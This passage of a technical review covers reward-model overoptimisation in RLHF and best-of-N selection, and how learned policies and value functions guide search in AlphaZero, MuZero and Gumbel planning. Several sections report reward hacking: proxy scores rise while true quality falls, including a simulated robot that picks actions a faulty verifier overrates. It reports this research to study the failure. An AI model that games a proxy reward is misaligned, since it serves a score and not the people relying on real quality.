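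Collecting new comparisons might do more. If engineers cover the same total distance d in k rounds and train a new reward model before each, the fitted curve predicts an extra gain of β·d·log k, assuming that α and β stay the same across rounds and that the rounds' distances add up to d. The paper did not test this prediction.

A similar rise and fall appears even when engineers train no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods adjust the policy directly so that it favours the chosen answer in each comparison. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries with three such methods and used GPT-4 to judge quality. As the permitted divergence grew, quality generally rose and then fell, and runs with a loose limit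 often reached their best quality after training on only a quarter of the data. The largest policy showed little or no decline under one of the three methods. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the form they had found for best-of-N, fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less well established than the rise and fall.

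### An accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that orders every pair of answers correctly always picks the best of the N. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this and shows that the same reward model can be a poor choice for policy-gradient training, the kind of reinforcement learning used in RLHF.

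Suppose a policy gives answer A or answer B with equal probability, and A is better. If the reward model scores A higher by 0.01, best-of-N picks A whenever A is in the sample, exactly as it would if the gap were 1. Policy-gradient training raises the policy's preference for A at a rate proportional to

$$p(1-p)(r_A - r_B)$$

where p is the current probability of A. With a gap of 1 the rate is 0.25, and with a gap of 0.01 it is 0.0025. Training is a hundred times slower, although the reward model ranks the answers perfectly in both cases.

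Reward variance is the spread of scores among the answers that the policy is likely to give. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time tenfold. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that works well for training one language model can work poorly for another.

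They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with another large reward model as the true reward. Five proxies, scaled to be comparable, correctly ordered 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers, and their variances ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. A sixth reward model ranked answers the same way as the true reward, but its scores were compressed, with a variance of 0.11. Training on it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26.

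This advantage is limited to early training. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models. The experimenters built one of them to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy is partly due to the experiment's design.

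### More comparisons allow more optimisation

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a reward model has learned from M comparisons, and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

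Their model starts from a large stock of possible answers, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a random fraction p of these answers relevant. The only information about rewards is the outcome of M comparisons, between pairs chosen without any knowledge of the rewards. They prove that the average gain Δ over a policy that ignores rewards satisfies

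$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

One part of the proof concerns divergence. An answer that the original policy picks has an ordinary, normally distributed reward. A standard inequality limits how much an average can change when one distribution replaces another at a given KL divergence. Here it gives, for every t > 0,

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This matches the initial rise with √D_KL that Gao and colleagues observed.

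The other part counts the relevant answers in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the average. The best possible policy picks the best of the roughly 2pM relevant answers, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the average.

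Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias show that a gain of this form is attainable. They compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers, which ranks the whole set. The policy then draws about e^K relevant answers from the set and picks the best. Its gain matches the upper bound up to a constant factor, with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM).

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM). In best-of-N, K is close to log N − 1, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about ten times as many candidates. Their constructive result depends on √M, so it supports only about three times as many. Neither gives a value for N, because p is an abstract measure of how far comparisons on one prompt help with another.

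The theorem also doesn't imply that true quality eventually falls. In the construction behind the lower bound, the proxy score is the expected true reward given the data, so a larger K can't reduce the expected gain. Divergence beyond log(pM) just adds no further gain. The paper's warning about overoptimisation at larger K depends on reward models being worse than this ideal, as they were in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

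In the empirical test, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from its preferences. The experimenters trained each proxy on ten dataset sizes, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached at any N.

With noiseless labels, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. When randomness in the gold model's preferences changed a third of the labels, it explained about 95% to 96%. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in √M explained only 80% and a straight line in M only 57%. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, against 99.2% for √(log M), and fitted slightly better with noisy labels. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with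 noiseless labels. There is therefore strong evidence that growth is very slow, but only modest evidence for the square root.

The experiment added data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand, so some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. The fits also test only the log M half of the law, because they use the best N for each proxy.

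The assumption of independent normal rewards is a strong idealisation. If rewards were independent, a comparison would reveal nothing about answers outside it, whereas a real reward model is useful because it generalises to new answers, as the proxies had to on all 128 test prompts. The gold scores also weren't normal on the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, where every distribution had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. Encouragingly, the formula still fitted, but the proof doesn't explain why.

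### Best-of-N on a simulated robot

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested selection from larger numbers of candidates on a simulated robot arm. The policy was a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each decision it proposed between 1 and 75 short action sequences. A verifier simulated each sequence for five control steps and scored it, weighting safety and task progress equally. The robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence and then planned again.

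The score in this study was a hand-written formula, so the errors came from the dynamics model, not a learned reward. The experimenters added noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects, or made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They ran 60 tasks ten times in each condition and counted an episode as a success only if the robot finished the task without breaking a safety constraint.

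| Verifier | N | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first proposal) | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Faulty, three kinds pooled | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

Across all tasks, the faulty verifiers removed much of the benefit of search but did not make the robot worse than without search. The reversals that the paper's title refers to occurred in particular groups of tasks, which Khattar and colleagues chose after seeing the results. On the hardest tasks near simulated human hands, with an over-responsive simulated arm, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. When they increased the runs per task to 18, safe completion in this group still fell, from 77% to 64%, but the pattern in a second group weakened. In both groups the predicted reward also fell between those two values of N, so neither is a clear case of true quality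 falling while the proxy rises.

The task of placing a frying pan fits that description better. With noisy object positions, the predicted reward of the chosen actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196 between N = 5 and N = 75, while their reward in the accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task, although its success rate reached 100% with an accurate verifier.

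The study also counted unsafe actions that the verifier had predicted to be safe, which a filter relying on the same faulty predictions can't remove. For each saved decision, the experimenters discarded every candidate with a predicted violation and picked the remaining one with the best task score. With noisy positions, unsafe picks rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Part of that rise may come from 268 decisions that the 5-candidate count leaves out because none of the candidates was predicted to be safe. The other two faults needed no such exclusion, and their unsafe picks rose from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42.

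### Finding the limit from labelled answers

A team that can check some answers doesn't need a general formula for the peak. Gui and colleagues show how to read it from the true quality of answers at each rank. Let Q(u) be the average quality of answers that outscore a share u of the policy's output. The factor behind the KL formula then gives the expected quality of the best-of-N winner:

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

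Q(u) is the true quality of answers at reward-model rank u, scaled from 0 to 1, and V(N) is the expected true quality of the top-ranked answer among N candidates. V provably can't change direction more often than Q does. If Q rises with rank and then falls near the top, V has a single peak, so a team can stop at the first N where one more candidate lowers V. The effect of that extra candidate depends mostly on the slope of Q near u = 1 − 1/N, which at N = 32 is around the top 3% of answers.

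They turned this into a cap on N and tested it on the 65 combinations of reward model and task described earlier, with 32 answers per prompt. They used half of the data to set the cap and the other half to check it. If the four top-scoring answers were worse than average on the first half, they set N to the value that had worked best there. Otherwise they kept N = 32.

The cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points across all 65 combinations, and by 9.2 points in the six failing Python combinations noted earlier. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had lost 5.9 points by N = 32. Three other reward models lowered accuracy from the second candidate onwards. One of these, Nemotron-340B, lost 7.6 points despite its 340 billion parameters.

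The limit can also change when the reward model and the candidate answers stay the same. In a separate test, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3 reward model scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When it received the question and the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 64 and showed no statistically clear fall afterwards. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen 6.0 points by N = 256. Hiding the question while keeping the usual chat format produced no clear fall, so the missing question does not fully explain the drop. Gui and colleagues suspect that the change of format contributed, so a cap measured with one prompt template may not hold for another.

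## How do a learned policy and value function guide the search?

Best-of-N works on summaries because the policy already drafts sensible text. A planner that samples candidates at random often has no good ones to choose from, even if it predicts and scores every candidate perfectly.

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a chain of states. At each state, one action moves the agent a step along the chain, and every other action sends it to a dead end that it can't leave. The only reward lies at the far end. The planner draws m random plans of n actions, simulates each with a perfect model, and keeps the plan with the highest value. If there are A actions at each step, only one plan in A^n stays on the chain, so the probability of drawing at least one such plan is

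$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m$$

With 10 actions available at each step, the chance that 1,000 uniformly random plans include the single best one is about 0.63 for plans of 3 steps and about 10⁻⁷ for plans of 10 steps. A better model wouldn't help, because the model here is already perfect.

A learned policy improves the candidate plans. If it gives the right action a probability of one half at each step, one 10-step plan in 1,024 stays on the chain, and a search over 1,000 plans finds such a plan about 62% of the time. A learned value function makes long plans unnecessary. Chang and colleagues note that an agent that simply followed the value function would avoid the failure. At each step, it could compare the ten next states and move to the only one with a value above zero, which takes 100 evaluations for ten steps.

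Real policies and value functions make mistakes, so many programs use them to steer a search instead of relying on them alone.

### One simulation in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its single neural network, which takes a board position and returns a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which is the expected result of the game. AlphaZero uses the rules of the game as an exact dynamics model.

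Before each move the program grows a search tree from the current position, using MCTS. In training it ran 800 simulations per move. Each simulation begins at the current position and moves down through positions already in the tree. At every position s it selects the move a with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Q(s,a) is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move so far, and N(s,a) is the number of those simulations. P(s,a) is the network's prior probability for the move. The constant c sets how much the program explores. This rule is called PUCT. Its second term is a bonus that shrinks each time the program examines the move and grows slowly while it examines others.

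Eventually a selected move leads to a position outside the tree. The program adds that position, stores the network's priors for the moves available there, and takes the network's value as its estimate of the result. If the game has ended, it uses the exact result instead. It then backs the value up the tree, updating the average value and visit count of every move on the path. At each level it converts the value to the other player's point of view, since a good position for one player is bad for the other.

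After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits. In training, it instead picks a move at random, with probability proportional to its visits, which makes the games more varied.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 69%, 30% and 1%. Values are chances of winning, from 0 to 1, and c is 1.5. For simplicity, every simulation through A returns 0.45 and every one through B returns 0.55. An untried move has a value of 0, as in MuZero, AlphaZero's successor (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*).

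| Simulations so far | Visits to A, B, C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Next move tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A (highest prior breaks the tie) |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.968 | 0.450 | 0.015 | A |
| 4 | 4, 0, 0 | 0.864 | 0.900 | 0.030 | B |
| 5 | 4, 1, 0 | 0.913 | 1.053 | 0.034 | B |
| 100 | 53, 47, 0 | 0.642 | 0.644 | 0.150 | B |
| 800 | 238, 562, 0 | 0.572 | 0.573 | 0.424 | B |

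The first four simulations go to A because the policy prefers it. By then B's bonus has grown enough for the search to try B, and the search keeps returning to B because its value is higher. After 800 simulations B has 70% of the visits, so the program plays B, although the policy alone would have picked A.

### When the search reaches an unlikely move

The program has still not looked at C. Until it does, C's score is 0.015√N, where N is the number of simulations so far. That reaches 0.55 at

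$$N = \left(\frac{0.55}{0.015}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}344$$

B also has a small bonus, about 0.016 by then, so C gets its first visit after about 1,420 simulations in this example. With MuZero's published constants, this takes nearly 1,800 simulations. A search of 800 simulations would not visit C in either case.

How soon the search first tries C depends heavily on the starting value of untried moves. If that value were 0.5 instead of 0, the search would try C within 100 simulations. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the current position, which sometimes gives a move like C an early visit.

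Now suppose that C wins only 10% of the time, but the network gives the position after it a value of 0.9. A search of 800 simulations never visits C and plays B. A search of 1,500 visits C, records 0.9, and immediately returns to it. If the network's values for the positions beyond C are correct, the next two visits return 0.1 each, C's average falls to 0.37, and the search goes back to the other moves. If those values are all too high as well, every further simulation goes through C. After about 2,500 simulations C has the most visits, and the program plays a losing move that a shorter search would have avoided.

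A low prior only delays the search from trying a move. The bonus of an untried move grows without limit as the search continues, so a long enough search tries every move. This helps the search find good moves that the policy underrates, but it also leads the search to try bad moves whose value the value function overestimates.

The benefit of this selectivity can be large. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) measured it in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. An MCTS program that added a bonus for moves favoured by a learned policy won 97% of its games against an ordinary MCTS program. Running the network halved the search speed, but doubling the number of simulations in the ordinary program gave it only a 56% win rate against the original.

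AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while its opponent Stockfish, then a leading chess program, examined 70 million. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero compensated for examining fewer positions by using its network to focus the search on the most promising sequences of moves.

### Shorter searches and averaged errors

The value function shortens each simulation. Without it, an MCTS program has to play each simulation to the end of the game, usually with random moves. In an even position, the result of one playout has a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging 100 independent playouts reduces the noise to 0.05, but the average still describes random play. A value function estimates the result of much better play in a single evaluation.

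A network makes the same error every time it evaluates the same position, so repeating the evaluation doesn't help. Its errors can cancel only across different positions.

Robot planners shorten their searches in the same way. TD-MPC2, a leading MPC method, simulates only three steps ahead and uses a learned value function to estimate the reward from later steps. Chang and colleagues explain that a short horizon limits the number of possible plans and the error that builds up in a learned dynamics model.

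The search's accuracy also depends on how the program combines the network's value estimates. Suppose 100 positions are all worth 0.5, and the network's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of the 100 estimates is typically within 0.01 of the true value, but the highest estimate is about 0.75 on average.

Traditional chess programs use minimax search, which assumes that each player picks the move with the best evaluation for them. The value of a position comes from a single evaluation at the end of the chosen line. Silver and colleagues argue that minimax carries the largest errors up to the root, whereas the averages in MCTS let errors cancel. They suggest this may be why AlphaZero combined a neural network with search so effectively, since earlier chess programs with neural networks had used minimax-style search and struggled to compete. Their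 paper has no experiment that isolates the effect.

The errors also cancel only partly. PUCT sends more visits to moves with high values, so overrated positions count more in the average than underrated ones. An error shared by a whole group of similar positions doesn't cancel at all, as the second version of C showed.

A drawback of averaging is that a move's value changes slowly when the search finds a strong reply to it. Suppose 100 simulations through a move averaged 0.6, and the search then finds a reply that reduces the move's value to 0.1. A minimax program would adopt the new value immediately, but the average takes 12 more simulations at 0.1 to fall below 0.55. If one precise reply decides the game, a small search can run out of simulations before its averages reflect that reply.

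### Training on the results of search

A search usually chooses better moves than its policy alone, so its choices can serve as training data. Anthony and colleagues built expert iteration on this idea. The "apprentice" is a network that picks moves quickly, and the "expert" is a tree search that uses the apprentice for guidance. Each round has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself to produce a set of positions.
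2. The expert searches each position and records its preferred moves.
3. A new apprentice learns to imitate those preferences.
4. The new apprentice replaces the old one inside the search, which makes a stronger expert.

An apprentice network can play stronger if it learns to predict the share of visits the search gave each move, rather than only the move the search chose. Anthony and colleagues trained one network to predict the chosen move and another to predict the visit shares. The two predicted the chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to winning roughly 57% of games between them. When two moves are almost equally good, their visit shares are similar, so training penalizes the network little for confusing them and focuses on positions where the choice matters.

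Silver and colleagues train AlphaZero on visit shares too, and add a second target for the value. If π_a is the share of visits to move a, p_a the network's probability for it, z the final result of the game and v the network's predicted result, the loss for one position is

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small term that discourages large network weights. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier Go program, used the same two targets. It began with random play and no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, report that it beat the previously published version of AlphaGo, which had defeated a human champion, by 100 games to 0.

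In the three-move example, the policy's target is 30% for A, 70% for B and 0% for C. Training therefore moves the policy towards B, and the next search reaches B sooner. Training also pushes C's probability below 1%, although the search never examined C and so had no evidence against it. If C is a good move, only the added noise is likely to make a later search try it.

The value target corrects a different mistake, which is a wrong estimate of a position's value. Suppose the network gives a position a value of 0.9, but the program wins only one game in ten from there. If a loss counts as 0 and a win as 1, the average squared error is 0.73. It would be 0.09 if the value were 0.1, the true average, so training lowers the estimate. The wrong values don't have to be identified in advance, because an overvalued move gets more visits in the search, the program plays it, the opponent exploits it,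 and the result under the game's rules is a loss.

This correction works best for overestimates. A move that the network undervalues gets few visits, so the program rarely plays it and gathers little evidence that the estimate was too low. Even an overestimate can persist if the opponent, which in self-play is the same program, doesn't find the reply that shows the move is bad. The correction also depends on an exact result at the end of the game, which a learned reward model can't provide.

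The value function's predictions also depend on who played the games it learns from. AlphaZero learns from games in which both sides search. Anthony and colleagues estimated that training a value function without severe overfitting would take more than 100,000 independent games. Generating that many with search was impractical, so they used games played by the policy network alone. Their value function therefore predicted the results of weaker play than search would produce. In robot control, Chang and colleagues link overestimated values to a similar mismatch, in which search chooses the actions but the value function is trained for a separate policy.

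### MuZero learns the rewards and the dynamics

AlphaZero must be given the rules of a game to look ahead. MuZero instead learns a model from experience, using three functions. The first turns past observations, such as recent board positions or video-game frames, into an internal state. The second takes an internal state and an action, and predicts the next internal state and the immediate reward. The third produces a policy and a value from an internal state. MuZero searches inside this learned model, with nearly the same selection rule as AlphaZero.

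Schrittwieser and colleagues train the three functions together. They take a recorded stretch of play and run the model forward for five steps, using the actions that the program took. They train the predicted rewards to match the observed rewards, the policy to match the visit shares of the search at each step, and the value to match the later results. The internal state only needs to contain whatever helps to predict those three quantities, so it doesn't have to resemble a board or a screen.

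Video games give rewards along the way, so the backup has to include them. If a simulation passes through predicted rewards r₁ to r_l and ends at a state with value v, its total is

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{\,l-1} r_l + \gamma^{\,l} v$$

where γ is a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less. With γ = 0.997, as in the Atari experiments, predicted rewards of 1 and 0 followed by a value of 5 give 1 + 0 + 0.994 × 5 = 5.97. An error in any of the predicted rewards or in the final value goes straight into the total.

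When a simulation reaches a finished game, AlphaZero uses the exact result, whereas MuZero still uses its network's prediction. Exact information enters MuZero's search only through training, when the program plays real moves and observes real rewards. For Atari, even the value function's training target is partly an estimate. It combines several observed rewards with the search's own value estimate for a later position, so an overestimate there can pass into the value function.

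MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. This is strong evidence that search can work with learned rewards, but only for rewards like MuZero's. Those are game results and scores, which, unlike the quality of a summary, the environment provides exactly after every real move.

### Search as policy optimisation with a penalty

PUCT looks like a rule of thumb, and its inventors did not derive it from a stated objective. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, found one that it approximately maximises. Write q for the values found by the search, π₀ for the network's policy, and y for any set of probabilities over the moves. AlphaZero's visit shares come close to the y that maximises

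$$\sum_a q_a\,y_a \;-\; \lambda_N\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, y), \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

where |A| is the number of legal moves. The first term is the expected value of a move drawn from y, and the second is a penalty for departing from the network's policy. The exact solution is

$$y_a = \frac{\lambda_N\,\pi_0(a)}{\alpha - q_a}$$

with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. A move gets a larger share if its prior is higher or its value is closer to α. The table applies this to the three-move example, with C's value still at 0.

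| Simulations | Penalty weight λ | Exact shares of A, B, C | Visit shares of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.365 | 63.0%, 36.5%, 0.4% | 70%, 30%, 0% |
| 100 | 0.146 | 52.3%, 47.5%, 0.2% | 53%, 47%, 0% |
| 800 | 0.053 | 29.7%, 70.2%, 0.1% | 29.8%, 70.3%, 0% |

The match occurs because each simulation adds one visit to the move that would raise the objective fastest. Grill and colleagues show that, if the exact solution stays fixed during the search, the remaining gap for any one move is at most (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N), where |A| is the number of possible moves and N is the number of simulations. With three moves and 800 simulations, the gap is at most 0.25 percentage points. With the 362 possible moves in Go and the same number of simulations, the bound is 31 points, which guarantees very little.

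This penalty resembles the one in RLHF, but RLHF normally holds the penalty's weight constant during training. Here the weight falls roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations, so four times as many simulations halve it. As the search runs longer, the penalty restrains it less, and the search relies more on the value function and less on the policy.

The other difference is the direction of the divergence. RLHF uses the divergence of the new policy from the old one, which makes the probability of a low-valued move shrink exponentially with the size of its value deficit. With the weights and values after 800 simulations, that would give C a probability of less than one in a million, while the reversed divergence gives it about one in 1,000. The search therefore keeps considering unlikely moves for longer, including those that were wrongly rated too low and those that were wrongly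 rated too high.

The divergence also measures how much selection a tree search applies. For a single move, the divergence of the visit shares from the priors after 800 simulations is 0.35, which is between the values for best-of-2 and best-of-3 calculated the same way. But if a program departed this far from its policy on each of 40 moves, the total divergence over the game would be about 14, compared with 10 for best-of-60,000.

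Grill and colleagues then replaced the visit shares with the exact solution, both for choosing moves and for training the policy. The new version performed well at every search budget they tested, while the original did much worse with few simulations. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) combined a penalised policy update with a learned model, without any deep search, and matched MuZero's results on Atari. At least in those games, a better update rule seems able to provide much of what search contributes to training.

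### Improving the policy with two simulations

AlphaZero's search can make a policy worse when it has few simulations. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. Three moves have values of 0, 0 and 1, and the policy gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Drawing a move from the policy gives an average value of 0.2. A two-simulation search that examines the two most probable moves and picks the better one always gets 0.

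Their solution is to choose at random which moves to examine, in a way that respects the policy. The program adds an independent random number g(a), drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each move's probability. The move with the highest total is then an exact draw from the policy, and the n highest totals give n different moves. After examining those n moves, the program picks the one with the highest

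$$g(a) + \log \pi_0(a) + \sigma(q_a)$$

where q_a is the value found for the move, and σ is any function that increases with it.

On average, this can't do worse than the policy. Without the last term, the program would pick the move with the highest g(a) + log π₀(a), which is an ordinary draw from the policy. Adding σ(q_a) changes that choice only if another move overtakes it, and because that move started with a lower total, it must have a higher value. So every change is an improvement, whatever the random numbers were. The argument works only if both steps use the same random numbers.

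In the example, the two examined moves include the third move 49% of the time. If σ gives enough weight to value, the program picks the third move whenever it is examined, so the average value rises from 0.2 to 0.49.

When there are more simulations than sampled moves, the method uses Sequential Halving. Given 200 simulations and 16 sampled moves, it divides the simulations equally among four rounds and drops the worse half of the remaining moves after each, so the last two moves get by far the most simulations.

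Danihelka and colleagues also changed the training target. In AlphaZero, the target probability for an unvisited move is zero, as it was for C. They instead assign every unvisited move the policy's average value, then raise or lower each move's probability according to its value. A move therefore doesn't lose probability merely because the search didn't visit it.

On a 9×9 Go board, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move in training, whereas Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with only 2. With 400 simulations on the full board, Gumbel MuZero did at least as well as MuZero, so its main advantage is when there are few simulations. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) reports a similar result in a puzzle game where new tiles appear at random. A version with the Gumbel method learned well from 2 simulations, but a version of MuZero designed for chance events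 did not.

The guarantee holds only if the search evaluates the moves correctly. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), which builds on the method, lists reliable value estimates and correct backups among its assumptions. Suppose a policy gives a winning move 80% and each of two losing moves 10%, and the value function wrongly rates one of the losing moves highest. With two simulations, the sample includes that move 51% of the time. If the program picks the move whenever it is sampled, the program wins 49% of its games, compared with 80% for the policy without search. With three simulations, the sample always includes the move, so the program loses every game.

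## How much does search add once the policy and value function are trained?

Search during play can add more than 2,000 Elo points in Go and almost nothing in some video games. These measurements cover only how much search helps in choosing moves. Search has usually also helped train the network by supplying better moves to imitate, and switching it off for a match doesn't remove that benefit.

### Go and chess with the search switched off

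Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero with and without search after 40 days of training. With five seconds of search per move, the program had a rating of 5,185. Its raw network, which played its most probable move without searching, had a rating of 3,055. A 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins about 75% of games, and a gap of 2,130 points means that the raw network would win roughly one game in 200,000. That rate is too low to confirm in a match of practical length, so the size of the gap depends on results against programs of intermediate strength.

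The raw network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan (Elo 3,144), the version that used search to beat the European champion in 2015. But the raw network had learned from 29 million games in which search chose the moves. The experiment included no network trained without search, so it doesn't show how much of that strength came from search during training.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) reports similar comparisons for the chess programs AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that builds on AlphaZero. The table gives their Elo ratings from a single tournament.

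| Program | Policy alone | Value function alone | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. A program that plays with the value function alone evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move that leads to the best one. This one-step comparison already provides 215 of AlphaZero's 693 points and 126 of Leela's 566.

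The gains from search are much smaller in chess than in Go, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable. The Go program had time for many thousands of simulations per move, and chess games often end in draws, which narrows rating gaps.

How a program divides its search time also matters. Ruoss and colleagues tested the chess engine Stockfish with 50 milliseconds for each legal move, and again with 1.5 seconds for the whole position, which is about the same total time. Its rating rose from 2,711 to 2,935 when it could spend the time on the moves it rated most promising.

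### Trading training for search in Hex

If search can make up for a weaker network, more training should be able to replace some search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex. Jones trained AlphaZero-style programs with searches of 64 nodes (positions in the search tree), then had the trained networks play on a 9×9 board with searches of 1 to 512 nodes. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyzes the data, notes that the search size was fixed during training, so any difference between two search sizes for the same network comes from search during play.

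Ten times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much search compute, down to a search of a single node. With 64 nodes on the 9×9 board, the best programs at each level of training compute C followed

$$\text{Elo} \approx 510\,\log_{10} C - 8{,}270$$

between random play, at about −1,900, and perfect play, at 0. C is the total number of arithmetic operations in training.

Suppose the target is −500, the strength of a player who would win about 5% of games against a perfect opponent. Solving the equation gives C ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁵ for a 64-node search. The other rows in the table come from applying the exchange rate to that figure, assuming that each node takes the same compute.

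| Nodes searched per move | Training compute needed for −500 Elo |
|---|---|
| 512 | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| 64 | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1 | 5.9 × 10¹⁶ |

Which row uses the least total compute depends on how many moves the program will play. Cutting the search from 64 nodes to 4 requires about 1.65 × 10¹⁶ more operations in training. Jones estimates that one evaluation by a network capable of perfect play on this board takes about 500,000 operations, so the smaller search saves about 30 million per move. It therefore reduces total compute only after about 550 million moves.

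Jones had expected search during play to need far less compute than training and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. The proposed explanation for the difference is that search has to solve only the current position, while training has to improve play across every position that might arise. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) gives some support to this explanation. It finds that positions in AlphaZero's games follow Zipf's law, with a few very common and a great many rare, so training has to cover many positions that will seldom come up again.

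Jones also found that a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of their games. This resembles best-of-N. If each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won, the player with twice the compute would win two-thirds of the time, because it would hold two-thirds of the numbers. Jones says the similarity may be a coincidence.

For any one network, however, Jones found that strength follows an S-shaped curve as search increases, flattening when the search is large. These programs also had exact rules and exact results, so the exchange rate doesn't show what happens when a search exploits a mistaken reward model.

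Later work suggests that the rate isn't unique to Hex, although the evidence is rough. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* reports that Neumann and Gros found strength grew with training compute in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago, but that finding concerns only training. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson considered five techniques, including MCTS, and estimated that 10 to 100 times more compute per use can replace a tenfold increase in training compute. In one comparison of language models in MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, using about 14 times as many tokens made up for having a tenth of the training compute, which is within that range.

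### A chess network that never looks ahead

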